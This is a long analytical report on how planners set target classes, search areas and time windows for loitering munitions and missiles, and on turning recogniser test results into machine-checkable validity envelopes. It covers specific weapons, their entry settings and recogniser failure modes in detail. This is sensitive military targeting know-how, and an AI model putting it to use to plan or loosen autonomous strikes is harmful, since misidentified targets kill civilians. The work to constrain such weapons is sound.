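# Mission planning software and the tested limits of autonomous weapons

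## What a planner decides before an autonomous weapon is launched

A loitering munition is an armed drone that can search or wait over an area before it attacks. It has a built-in warhead and destroys itself when it strikes, so it has more in common with a missile than with the reusable drones that fire missiles and fly home. The main difference from a homing missile is that a loitering munition can search for a target for much longer and over a wider area. The people who launch one may therefore know the broad category of target it will attack, such as tanks or air defence systems, without knowing when or where the attack will happen, as Bode and Watts (2023) point out in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, a study based on a catalogue of 24 of these weapons.

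Manufacturers developed the first loitering munitions in the 1980s and early 1990s to attack air defence radars. A military may know that such a radar is in a region without knowing exactly where. Later models attack armoured vehicles and people. Most of those on sale today have a camera and a radio link, and their makers advertise that an operator approves each strike and can call it off. Control is harder when a loitering munition or missile finds and attacks a target after launch without anyone approving the choice. People then exercise most of whatever control they have over the attack before launch.

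### Who picks the target

The usual reference for distinguishing autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons is the US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09. It defines a weapon system as autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose and attack targets with no further action by an operator. This includes operator-supervised weapons, where an operator watches and can stop an attack. A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has already selected.

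The US Department of Defense defines a "specific target group" as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks or a particular flotilla of ships. The definition expressly excludes a general class of target and a specific type, such as one model of tank. A planner who tells a weapon to search for that model of tank within a marked area has therefore not selected a target under this definition. The weapon is autonomous because it selects the target itself later, when it finds a match in that area.

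"Fire and forget" missiles are close to the boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. Their seekers may lock on to a target only after launch, yet the department counts them as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that maximize the chance that only the chosen targets are in view when the seeker switches on. The classification therefore depends partly on how people aim and time the shot. If a crew fired the same missile so that its seeker switched on over a busy stretch of sea, it would be hard to call it semi-autonomous.

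*The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul, They Need an Update*, published by Just Security, gives an example of how a mission can cross the line into autonomous target selection while the weapons are in the air. Aerial reconnaissance spots a formation of tanks, and a brigade launches a swarm of drones at it 20 minutes later. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may now hunt for single tanks in the area, and whether anyone could still be said to have selected those tanks. Reconnaissance had identified the formation as enemy tanks, but the drones' own sensors and software now have to make that identification again for each vehicle they find.

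The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, explains that the US classifies these weapons mainly by the operator's role in choosing and engaging targets, and much less by their technical sophistication. A radar-hunting drone from the early 1990s can arguably meet the definition of an autonomous weapon, while a far more capable modern one may count as semi-autonomous because its owners require a person to approve every strike. The primer also notes that US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, contrary to a common belief.

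These definitions may change. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, but no replacement appears to have been made public by early December. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that the update should broaden the term "autonomous weapon system" to include command software that picks targets and assigns drones to them. By contrast, people use the planning software in this report to write down what a weapon may do, and the weapon picks its target later.

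### The three settings

The official US position is that people exercise a good deal of judgment before an autonomous weapon is launched, even if nobody approves the individual attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) describes the judgment that the directive requires as involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. A person has to assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, and after that it can operate on its own.

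For a weapon that selects its own targets, planners record much of this judgment before launch as settings in a software planning tool. The tool converts the settings into a mission file, which it passes to the weapon. Three of the settings matter most here.

The target-class library is the set of target types the weapon is to look for, stored as signatures, templates or a trained model. The search area is the ground or sea where it may look for and attack them. The time window is the period when it may do so.

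The settings are simple to enter, but each has consequences that are easy to miss. A planner who chooses a target class from the library accepts that the weapon may attack anything it identifies as a member of that class, possibly including objects that nobody had in mind. The search area covers everything inside its boundary, including farm machinery, parked lorries, and roofs and trees that hide part of a vehicle. The time window determines the light in which the sensor will work and how old the planner's information about the area will be at the time of an attack.

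Bode and Watts group measures like these under the heading of human control. Drawing on earlier studies by arms-control researchers and campaigners, they separate limits built into the weapon, such as limits on target type, from limits on where and for how long people use it. They add a third element: the people in charge must understand what will fall within a target profile, "both intended and unintended objects of attack". This third element is the most difficult because a planner can see the edges of a box on a map, but only tests can show how the weapon's recogniser behaves inside it and what it will mistake for a tank.

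### Why a test result may not carry over

A target recogniser is the sensor and software used to identify objects that belong to a class the weapon may attack. Some compare a signal with stored signatures. Others are learned, meaning engineers train a model on many examples, usually images, until it separates targets from everything else. When Bode and Watts compiled their catalogue in 2023, they found references to AI for only two loitering munitions. By 2026, according to CSIS, automatic target recognition was routine in Ukraine.

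A learned recogniser applies a rule that nobody wrote down. Training picks out whatever features happened to separate the examples, and these may not be the features a person would use. Testers measure the recogniser's error rate on a sample of cases, so the rate depends on the sample as well as the recogniser. It is a good guide to new cases of the same sort, but it may be a poor guide to cases that differ in ways that affect the recogniser's output. People often can't identify those cases by looking.

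Automatic emergency braking, which many new cars have, is an everyday example. It uses cameras, and sometimes radar, to detect a pedestrian and stop the car. *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025) tested three small SUVs at night. Each car was driven at 40 km/h towards an adult mannequin on a crosswalk, with street lighting of 0, 10 or 20 lux. The mannequin wore plain black, plain white, black with a reflective running jacket, or black with reflective strips on the joints and limbs. The strips help human drivers a great deal, because people readily recognise the way a walking body moves.

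The strips did not help the cars. When the mannequin wore plain black, the Mazda slowed by 30% on an unlit road and by 84% under the brightest street lighting. With strips added to the same clothes, it did not slow at all, whatever the lighting. The Honda slowed for black or white clothing when the street lights were on, but never for the strips or the jacket. The Subaru stopped completely in all but one trial.

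Kidd and Spivey are not sure why this happened. They suggest that the strips may have broken up the human outline the software expected. They also suspect that the standard test mannequin is part of the problem, since manufacturers who know what the testers will use may end up with software that works better on the mannequin than on real pedestrians.

This study used only three cars and no more than three runs for each combination of crossing direction, lighting and clothing. But later tests by AAA, the American motoring organisation, had similar results. In *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), a full set of high-visibility workwear did not worsen the systems' performance by day and sometimes improved it. At night, it helped some cars avoid the pedestrian but caused others to miss the pedestrian completely.

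An average can hide a system's failures. Across all 167 of Kidd and Spivey's trials, the cars shed 53% of their speed on average, but that figure describes none of the three cars and doesn't show that two of them failed to respond to a pedestrian in reflective strips. A single accuracy figure for a target recogniser could hide similar failures.

Conditions have to be tested in combination. Under 20 lux of street lighting, the Mazda did well when the mannequin wore black but failed when it wore strips. A list that recorded "20 lux" as a tested and approved condition, without mentioning clothing, would have been misleading.

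Human intuition is a weak guide to which new conditions are safe. Most people would wrongly assume that reflective strips make a pedestrian easier to detect. A planner who judges a new search area to be much like the test range, or even a bit clearer, may be making the same mistake.

The comparison has limits. The braking systems failed by missing a person who was there. A weapon can also fail to detect its target, which usually wastes the munition. The more serious error for a weapon is a false alarm, in which it mistakes a tractor or a bus for a target and attacks it, and the braking tests did not measure false alarms. A car also has a driver who may still brake, while an autonomous weapon may have nobody watching it.

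### A mission outside the tested conditions

Validated conditions are the combinations of target, sensor geometry (roughly, the distance and angle from which the sensor views the object) and surroundings in which tests have shown that the recogniser performs acceptably. These conditions are normally recorded in a test report, which a planner may never have read. A validity envelope is a machine-readable statement of these conditions that software can use to check a mission.

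In a hypothetical case, testers have shown that a recogniser reliably identifies one type of armoured vehicle in open farmland by day. A planner selects that vehicle type, a search area that includes the edge of a town, and a time window that runs until an hour after dark. The weapon would accept all of these settings, but a planning tool that holds a validity envelope can detect that nobody has tested the recogniser among buildings or at night.

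The planning software could apply a hard limit, which stops the mission file from being produced and which the planner cannot lift. The planner would have to redraw the area and shorten the window, or give up the mission. The software could instead apply an overridable limit, which blocks the file until an authorised person lifts it and the override is recorded. Or it could show an advisory warning, which the planner can dismiss while the mission goes ahead.

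A hard limit is appealing because the Department of Defense already tells its commanders to use these weapons in a manner consistent with their testing, and software that blocked untested missions would enforce that instruction. The planning stage may also be the last point at which anyone can catch an untested mission.

A mission outside the validated conditions is untested, but it might still go well. The Subaru stopped for nearly everything Kidd and Spivey put in front of it, including clothing that the standard mannequin does not wear. A tool that limited the car to its original test conditions would have ruled out many situations that the car handled without trouble. Refusing missions has disadvantages in war too, and the department allows for them. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives, and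 expressly not as reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". The planner may also have information that the software lacks, for instance that everyone has left the town.

The software can work out the terrain from the search area and the light from the time window, but the planner's three settings don't indicate whether there will be smoke, fresh snow or a camouflage net. A mission could therefore pass every check and still put the recogniser in conditions nobody has tested it in.

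When a planner asks for a mission outside the validated conditions, the software could refuse it, hold it until someone with authority accepts the risk, or give a warning and carry on. The right choice depends first on whether anyone can state the limits precisely enough for software to check, and then on how people behave when software blocks their plans. It may well differ from one mission setting to another, since a planner can often shrink a search area in a few minutes, while an untested target type requires trials.

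## How target classes, search areas and time windows are set today

A planning tool can check only what planners enter into it, and the entries differ a good deal from weapon to weapon. For one Israeli drone, crews set a patrol area, and the weapon carries a library of radar signals. For a British anti-tank missile, an air force briefing lists a position and several distances as entries, but no target type. Less is public about the newest drones that use machine learning to recognise targets. Much of the public information comes from Ukrainian specialists who took wreckage apart, and they have described what the drones look for better than where or for how long they search.

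### The Harpy's library and patrol area

Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) builds the Harpy to destroy air defence radars. IAI's product page calls the weapon fully autonomous and says it can be launched without prior intelligence on the target's location. *HARPY* (2025), the current brochure, also claims "unmatched mission success in combat". IAI does not explain in either document how crews set the target library or the search area.

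Defense Update's *Harpy Air Defense Suppression System*, an undated trade article that covers events up to 2005, describes how crews plan the mission in the battery's ground control centre and program each drone before launch. A set of waypoints defines the patrol area. Once the drone is there, its seeker searches for radar signals along and across the flight track. When it picks one up, the software compares the signal with a library of hostile emitters and ranks the threat. If the signal matches, the drone dives almost vertically and detonates just above the antenna. If the radar switches off first, the drone can break off and go back to loitering. If it finds no radar, it destroys itself over a designated area.

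People can inspect a radar library fairly easily. An entry typically holds measured properties of a radar's signal, such as its frequency and pulse timing. An analyst can compare the entry with a civilian radar's signal to see whether the two might be confused, but can't inspect a learned recogniser in this way.

A match identifies only a signal. A radar parked beside a block of flats produces the same match as one in an empty field, and according to Defense Update, the airburst is also meant to damage the facilities around the antenna. Keeping the weapon away from civilians therefore depends mainly on the search area setting.

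Waypoints are an awkward way to set a search area. They describe where the drone flies, but the ground at risk extends to either side as far as the seeker can pick up a signal and the drone can dive on it. A planning tool that checked only the waypoints would miss a town just off the route. It would also need the seeker's range to map the area where an attack might happen.

Defense Update does not describe a separate entry for time, so fuel may be the main limit on search time. The Harpy can search for 2.5 hours and travel more than 300 miles, according to Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare*, whereas HARM, an American missile for the same job, has about 4.5 minutes and 55 miles. A planner who sends a Harpy therefore relies on information about the area for more than 30 times as long as with HARM.

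It is uncertain how much of this describes real use. Bode and Watts note that it remains unclear whether any armed force has fielded weapons like the Harpy in an autonomous mode.

IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) describes a newer, smaller version of the drone with a camera and infrared seeker alongside the radar seeker, and advertises automatic search and engagement of stationary and moving targets "of all types". A library of radar signals can't cover a target that isn't transmitting, so the weapon must hold some other description of such targets. IAI doesn't specify the target types, the form of that description or any conditions in which it has been tested. According to the brochure, crews can call off an attack.

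### Brimstone's five entries

Brimstone is a British missile that aircraft fire at armoured vehicles. Its radar works at 94 GHz, a frequency high enough to produce detailed images for its recognition software. CSIS's profile of the missile describes two modes for the original version. In direct mode, the pilot designates the target before release. In indirect mode, which is for targets beyond the crew's line of sight, the missile searches a preset "kill box" and attacks vehicles that it identifies there, so the crew may never see the vehicle it hits.

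*The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon* (Mulholland, 2006), an RAF squadron leader's briefing to an American industry association, lists the entries for such a mission: target position, start search, stop search, self-destruct and attack mode. The list is headed "Manual data entry - future", so it is unclear whether crews could already type the values in. The briefing does not explain the reasons for the entries, but a drawing shows them along a flight path and makes the purpose of each fairly clear.

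The target position, given as a latitude, longitude and altitude, ties the search to the place where someone believes there is a target. The drawing shows the real target a little way from that point, so the crew need not know its exact position.

The seeker doesn't start looking for targets until the missile reaches the start-search distance. If it looked earlier, the missile could attack a vehicle under its flight path, possibly one belonging to the crew's own side. The seeker stops looking at the stop-search distance, to keep it from finding targets beyond the target area. A missile that has found no target by then flies on to the self-destruct distance and blows itself up, so that it doesn't run out of energy and land with a live warhead.

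The attack mode determines how several missiles share out the work. There are three:

- In a point attack, all the missiles search the same area.
- In a column attack, a crew fires three or six missiles at a line of vehicles. Each missile counts along the line to a different vehicle, depending on how many weapons the crew selected and the order of release.
- In an area attack, a crew fires between three and 12 missiles, and each generates its own search area from the target position, its weapon number and its place in the release order.

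The area attack would be the hardest for a planning tool to check. The crew enter one position, but the missiles may search up to 12 different patches of ground, which nobody has drawn on a map. A tool that checked only the terrain at the target position could find open farmland and approve a mission in which the outermost missile searches a village. To avoid this, the tool would have to reproduce the missile's calculation and check every patch. It would also need the width of the strip that the radar sweeps, since the start and stop distances give only the length.

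Brimstone has no time window on the list, and it hardly needs one because its short range limits its flight time, as a time window would for a loitering munition. CSIS gives the original missile a range of 8 to 20 km, and covering 20 km at the speed of sound takes about a minute. The crew's information about the area therefore has little time to go out of date during the flight.

None of the five entries sets a target class either. Mulholland describes the missile as highly effective against tanks, armoured personnel carriers, self-propelled guns and air defence units, but a crew cannot use the entries to select only tanks. The target classes seem to have been fixed in the seeker's software. If so, crews could control what the missile attacked only by choosing where to point it.

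The same briefing lists urban environments and man-made structures as future work for the seeker's algorithms. The RAF therefore knew in 2006, just after the missile had passed its acceptance trials, that the algorithms needed more development for towns. Yet nothing in the list of entries describes the surroundings, so a position on the edge of a town has the same format as one on an open plain. If a rule kept crews from searching in towns, it was presumably in their training or their orders.

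According to CSIS, the RAF made an urgent request in 2007 for a version that also had a laser seeker, and had it in service by the end of 2008. A crew can mark the target for this version with a laser beam. The choice of what to attack then no longer depends on the recogniser's limits, but someone has to be able to see the target.

### Recent drones with learned recognisers

*Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (AIN with the Molfar Intelligence Institute, November 2026), a study of Russia's autonomous long-range weapons, distinguishes drones that home in on an object an operator has chosen from drones that search a given area for given types of target. Homing runs on a computer the size of a credit card. Finding and classifying targets needs a more powerful computer, such as Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a civilian module that costs a few hundred dollars. AIN believes that the hardware and software for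 an unsupervised search already exist, and that the only remaining step is to remove the person who confirms the target.

Russia's Lancet is an example of homing. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes how a reconnaissance drone sends video to a ground station, the target is selected there, and the Lancet receives the target's coordinates and selected images. A weapon used this way needs no search area in this report's sense, because somebody has already picked out the object. A Lancet operator has described switching on an AI feature for the final approach. The drone's maker, ZALA Aero, advertises better target recognition and credits the Lancet with hitting fast naval drones, but Ukrainian specialists who watched footage of a naval strike told CSIS that even the final approach looked more like a person steering.

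The V2U, which Russia has used since early 2025, appears to actually search for targets. Ukraine's military intelligence agency, HUR, concluded that it can "autonomously search for and select targets" (Long War Journal, *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition*, 2025). Russian forces reportedly launch it in groups of two to about six.

Ukrainian examinations of Russia's V2U drone conflict on whether anyone can intervene after launch. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (2025) describes a modem with a Ukrainian SIM card that could let an operator fly the drone by video over the mobile network. CSIS, also relying on Ukrainian examinations, reports that V2Us lack the parts needed for operator control and judges that the weapon is probably fully autonomous. The examiners may have had drones from different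 batches. The difference matters because, without a link, nobody could end a search that is going wrong.

HUR believes that the V2U navigates by comparing its camera images with stored photographs of the terrain. Somebody has to choose and load those photographs, so they reveal something about where the drone is meant to go. But they don't set a search boundary, because a drone that can locate itself can still attack something outside the intended area unless its software also forbids that.

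Whether a target class works depends partly on what else is in the area. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* describes recognising armoured vehicles and howitzers as very achievable, because they look so different from anything else the drone is likely to see. But both armies also carry soldiers to the front in civilian vehicles, which a drone would find very hard to distinguish from other cars and vans unless it saw uniformed soldiers get in. To hit that traffic, a planner would need a class that covers civilian vehicles in general, and then only the search area and time window would protect the people using them.

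The most detailed public account of a learned target library concerns a Russian Molniya drone that exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, killing three people. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), operators had directed the drone to the station, and its software then selected a target on the final stretch. Its developers had reportedly trained the software to recognise propane tanks, but the drone failed to get round a nearby building and never reached them.

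The account comes from the New York Times. According to Meduza's summary, *NYT* (2026), the newspaper relied on Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators. They found no antenna for an operator link, but did find an unencrypted Nvidia module with terrain images and code that showed which kinds of target the drone could recognise and attack. Reporters photographed such modules in two other drones, but the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article.

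If this account is right, the operator set the destination, but the developers had already fixed the target classes during training. It isn't clear whether an operator could have switched a class off. If the classes are fixed inside the model, the mission file may contain no target class for the planning tool to check against a validity envelope, and the tool would have to identify the model instead.

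The Molniya case also shows a problem that a validity envelope can't solve. Propane tanks at a petrol station are ordinarily civilian objects, but if a recogniser found them reliably in well-tested conditions, nothing in the envelope would make the software refuse the mission. People should decide on legal and moral grounds whether a class belongs in the library before anyone tests how well the recogniser finds it.

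According to AIN, some armed forces may not want limits of any kind because even an error rate of 25% stops mattering to an attacker with enough cheap drones. This reasoning holds only for errors that waste a drone. When drones hit the wrong things, sending more of them makes the result worse, and the software discussed in this report is useful only to a military that takes such errors into account.

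Toggweiler's *Ukraine*, written for the Swiss news site Watson, reports that a Ukrainian unit's autonomous drones killed Russian soldiers and destroyed a lorry in a test that became public two years later. Meduza, citing the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov, reports that Ukrainian forces are now testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. Neither report gives the target classes or the boundaries of the search. Until then, the Russian and Ukrainian armies had widely used machine vision only in the last part of an attack, after an operator had chosen the target.

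Anduril, an American company, makes the Altius drones and Lattice, the software that coordinates them. Just Security describes drones that can recognise and track targets and hunt in groups under one operator. Anduril has marketed the Altius as having an "operator on the loop", meaning a supervisor who can step in, but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator makes the final decision on each target. The difference matters because a badly chosen search area mostly wastes the operator's attention if the operator must approve every attack, but can lead to an attack that the operator fails to stop in time if the operator only supervises. Just Security does not report who chooses the target classes, or whether Lattice limits the drones to a set area or time.

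Another difficulty with learned recognisers is that, unlike a printed list of target types, they change. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* notes that operators still have to adapt and retrain models for new or complex environments. CSIS describes a Russian system, Mushtra-E, that automates the whole cycle of collecting images, validating them, retraining the network and loading it back on to the drones. One version is for tactical units in the field. Its developer, Kronshtadt, has a record of promising more than it delivers, and CSIS does not report how widely the system is used.

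Retraining a model in the field is a sensible response to an enemy who keeps changing camouflage, but it means the existing test results may no longer hold. The retrained model may do better against newly camouflaged vehicles and worse in conditions where the old one was reliable, and nobody will know until it is tested again. A planning tool that kept applying the old model's validity envelope would give false assurance, so each envelope has to apply only to one version of the model and expire when that version is replaced.

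None of these accounts of the V2U, the Molniya or the Altius includes a limit on where the drone may attack or how long it may search. Such limits may exist but be unpublished. Bode and Watts found similar gaps when they compiled their catalogue, and they urged states to release more technical detail and to control how long and over what area such weapons can operate.

### What planning tools already check

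Planning software does many calculations before a launch, mostly about flight. BAE Systems' *Mission management and precision engagement* lists optimal routing, coordination of several aircraft, timing so that they arrive together, an estimate of the target area and a "weapon launch acceptability region". This region is the set of positions from which a released weapon can reach its target. BAE's tools account for wind, terrain, and the aircraft's flight and sensor performance.

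A launch region is similar to a validity envelope. Engineers work out in advance where a weapon can perform and put the result into software, which checks each plan against it. Some of these limits concern the seeker. In trials of a later Brimstone, the only miss was a very short shot that left the missile too little time to acquire its target. A planning tool could rule out such a shot from distance and speed alone.

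Some planning tools also simulate the flight. Northrop Grumman's *BQM-74F Aerial Target* describes one that verifies each mission with a built-in simulation of how the aircraft moves and turns. The BQM-74F is a drone used for target practice, so its missions involve no target recognition. According to Defense Update, a radar simulator tests the Harpy's seeker head before launch. This test can show that the seeker is working, but not whether it suits the area where the crew are about to send it.

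BAE does not mention comparing a planned mission with the test record of a target recogniser. "Sensor performance" on its list could include something like this, but it probably means range and field of view. The page doesn't mention no-strike areas either, although comparing a search area with a map of hospitals and schools would be simple geometry. BAE also promises customers that they can "engage any target, anywhere, under any condition", with none of the limits a validity envelope would set. However, this is a sales page rather than a specification, and classified or proprietary tools may do more.

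The existing checks work because engineers can calculate a flight path from known physics and a good map. But they have to run trials to find out how often a recogniser will mistake a tractor for a tank in wet woodland, and software can use that error rate only if someone has recorded the trial conditions in a machine-readable form.

The table lists the settings of the weapons that search, or could search, for their own targets. "Not reported" means the setting does not appear in the accounts discussed above.

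| Weapon | Form of target library | Area setting | Time or distance setting | If it finds no target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Library of hostile radar signals | Waypoints that define a patrol area | Endurance of about 2.5 hours; separate time entry not reported | Destroys itself over a designated area |
| Brimstone, indirect mode | Recognition software in the missile; no class entry on the 2006 list | Target position; in an area attack, each missile derives its own search area | Start-search, stop-search and self-destruct distances | Destroys itself at the set distance |
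| V2U | Target-recognition software; classes not reported | Stored terrain photographs for navigation; search boundary not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Molniya with AI targeting | Trained model, reportedly including propane tanks | Destination chosen by an operator; search boundary not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Altius with Lattice | Recognition software; classes not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

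## Turning test results into limits that software can check

To turn a test report into a validity envelope, engineers first label each trial with its conditions. They then calculate the error rate for each set of conditions and decide which sets the software should allow. They also have to decide how the software should handle a mission whose conditions fall between those they tested.

### Labelling the conditions

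In the 1990s, US Air Force researchers were already labelling tests of target recognisers by "operating condition", their term for anything that may change how a target looks to the sensor. They group these conditions by whether they concern the target, the sensor or the environment. In *The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)*, Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross apply the scheme to MSTAR, a public set of synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images of vehicles from flights in Alabama in 1995 and Florida in 1996. SAR combines echoes from along a flight path into a detailed picture.

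The target heading covers the vehicle's type and version, the equipment fitted to it and the position of moving parts such as the turret. The sensor heading covers noise and the depression angle, which is how steeply the radar looks down at the vehicle. The environment heading covers which flights an image came from. Background objects that might be mistaken for a vehicle fall into six kinds, including isolated trees, fence corners and parts of large buildings.

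The target list is long because a vehicle's appearance to radar changes easily. *ATR Performance Modeling and Estimation* (Dudgeon, 1998) mentions open hatches, fuel drums, tow cables, shovels and camouflage nets. Turning the vehicle by a few degrees barely changes its outline but rearranges the grainy pattern of bright and dark spots in a radar image. The background varies even more than the target and is harder to model.

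Researchers also distinguish standard from extended operating conditions. In a standard test, the test images closely resemble the training images. For MSTAR, researchers usually train the recogniser on images taken at a depression angle of 17° and test it on images taken at 15°. In an extended test, they deliberately change the conditions. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) uses depression angles of 30° and 45°, different versions of a vehicle, and added noise. An envelope needs both kinds of test, because a standard test alone doesn't show how far conditions can change before the recogniser fails.

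### What recognisers do when conditions change

Learned recognisers have scored about 99% on the standard MSTAR test for several years. But researchers warned as early as 2004 that high scores on it were partly an artefact, because the training and test images of each vehicle shared the same background. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, repeated their check with a modern network. He blanked out the middle of every image, which removed the vehicle, then trained and tested the network on the remaining frame of ground. It still named the right vehicle 73% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

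The survey *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020) adds that all the MSTAR test images are public, so developers can tune their methods to those images. A recogniser could therefore score very well on MSTAR but still be poor at recognising tanks in other images.

A newer benchmark measures this loss more directly. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATRNet-STAR*, used a drone to collect radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle in a city, a factory, woodland, and areas of sandstone and bare soil. They trained ten recognisers on some conditions and tested them on others, with these results:

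| What changed | Training images | Test images | Best recogniser | Worst recogniser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (standard test) | Random 70% of all images | Remaining 30% | 96% | 76% |
| Scene | Sandstone and bare soil | City, factory and woodland | 34% | 13% |
| Depression angle | 15° | 30°, 45° and 60° | 43% | 22% |
| Side of the vehicle in view | One 60° sector | The other 300° | 29% | 15% |
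| Radar frequency band | X band | Ku band | 89% | 61% |
| Polarisation of the radar waves | One setting | Three other settings | 85% | 49% |

The best recognisers performed almost as well on a new radar band, but all ten performed very badly with a new scene or viewing angle. Someone writing an envelope could therefore set fairly loose limits on some conditions but would have to set very strict ones on others, and could only tell which from the tests.

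The standard test score was also a poor guide to which recogniser would do best outside that test. SARATR-X had the highest standard score, 96%, but scored 20% in new scenes and under 3% in woodland, which is about the same as guessing. HDANet scored 89% on the standard test but was the best of the ten in new scenes, with 34%.

Shaya's experiments on the same images explain part of the loss. His network scored 97% on new images from the scenes it had trained on and 23% in other scenes. When he blanked out everything except the vehicle, the score in the other scenes rose to 31%, so the background caused some of the loss but not most of it. A test at the site where the training images were taken therefore can't support an envelope entry for "farmland" in general. Testers need to use farmland that wasn't in the training images.

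These percentages don't translate directly into a weapon's error rates. The recognisers had to choose among 40 vehicle types, some of them very similar, and a weapon that confused two models on its target list would still hit a valid target. But every test image contained one of the 40 vehicles, so the scores don't measure how often a recogniser would mistake a shed or an unlisted tractor for a target. Camera-based recognisers have a similar problem. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) found that ready-made detectors still need training on images from the intended military setting, especially for small objects and aerial views.

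### What an entry needs

Each entry in an envelope describes one combination of conditions and the error rates that testers measured under those conditions. The table gives an invented example for a camera-guided loitering munition and shows where a planning tool could find the matching facts about a mission.

| Field | Example entry | Where the mission's value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Target class and variant | One type of armoured vehicle, two named variants | Target-class library |
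| Sensor angle | 25° to 35° below the horizontal, from all sides of the vehicle | Planned height and flight path |
| Range to target | 1 to 2 km | Planned height and flight path |
| Terrain | Open farmland, no buildings within 200 m | Search area and a land-cover map |
| Season | May to September, no snow | Date |
| Light | Sun at least 10° above the horizon | Time window and location |
| Weather | Dry, visibility over 5 km | Forecast |
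| Countermeasures | No nets, smoke or decoys | Intelligence reports, if any |
| Model version | Fingerprint of the exact software | The weapon itself |
| Missed targets | 12 in 240 passes (95% interval about 3% to 9%) | Compared with the highest rate allowed |
| False attacks | None in 300 km² of farmland (95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01 per km²) | Compared with the highest rate allowed |

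The entry has to record the conditions testers covered, which may be narrower than those the sensor can handle. SAR works in any weather, but Liu and colleagues flew mostly between 8 pm and 2 am, in light winds and without rain. They also kept the vehicles apart and left out crowded places such as car parks. An envelope based on their images should therefore cover only dry weather and well-spaced vehicles until someone tests other conditions.

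Planners don't know which way a vehicle will be facing, and planning software can't check this before launch, so testers have to cover every side of the vehicle. They should record the error rate for the worst side as well as the average.

Missed targets and false attacks need separate fields because a recogniser can be good at avoiding one and bad at avoiding the other. *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis* (Jacques, 2002) presents both in a "confusion matrix", a table of how often the recogniser gives each possible answer for each kind of object. The columns can include civilian vehicles that testers expect in the area. If the recogniser has no template for such a vehicle, it can only label the vehicle a target or background clutter. The matrix can also vary with which side of the vehicle is in view.

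US test guidance already covers part of this process. According to *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026), supplementary guidance from the Pentagon's digital and AI office covers how to measure performance across a system's "operational envelope", while the core rules for buying software are less specific. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) proposes a similar approach for AI agents in headquarters, in which testers would define a bounded mission and tie their confidence in the agents to that mission.

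### Formats from automated driving

Car makers have worked on a similar problem for years. A self-driving system that is safe on a dry motorway may be unsafe on a snowy lane, so its makers define an operational design domain (ODD), the operating conditions under which the system is "specifically designed to function". These conditions include restrictions on weather, place and time of day. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) reproduces this definition, the usual one, from the engineering standard SAE J3016.

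J3016 provides the concept of an operational design domain but no list of conditions. ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023), a standard for highly automated vehicles, adds a hierarchy of conditions and rules for writing them down. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) lists the standard's top-level categories as scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. ISO 34503 doesn't cover how to test each condition or monitor it on the road.

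OpenODD, released in April 2025 by the car industry standards body ASAM (2025), is closest to what a planning tool needs. It provides a data model and file formats that software can read, including spreadsheets and YAML, a plain-text format. It also separately describes the conditions a vehicle is designed for, the conditions its owners intend to use it in, and the conditions around it at a given moment. For a weapon, these would be the validity envelope, the planned mission and the situation in flight.

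Before a military could use such a format, the list of conditions would need to include target variants, sensor angles and countermeasures. Each set of conditions would also need test results attached, because a validity envelope has to describe what tests have shown a system can do, whereas an ODD describes what engineers designed it to do.

The format also has to specify how to treat unlisted conditions. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes two modes in OpenODD: restrictive mode, which treats anything unlisted as outside the domain, and permissive mode, which treats it as inside. If testers never thought about snow, a permissive envelope would allow a mission in snow. Restrictive mode is the only sensible default for a weapon, although it will block some missions over conditions that make no difference.

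Checking a mission against such a file is quick. *VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) describes a tool that translates YAML into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, a program that looks for values that make all the formulas true. The paper's example is a parking assistant that works in curved spaces longer than 12 m. The rules exclude wet or snowy spaces where the car would be on the hard shoulder or partly in a traffic lane. The solver correctly found that a 13 m curved space on a snowy hard shoulder was outside the domain. The team tested up to 5,000 situations against a domain with 1,000 variables, and the running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of situations.

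### Conditions that fail in combination

The parking rule excludes snow only when the location is also bad. A weapon's envelope must also specify combinations of conditions, as the braking tests with reflective strips showed, so separate lists of approved targets, angles and terrains would be unsafe.

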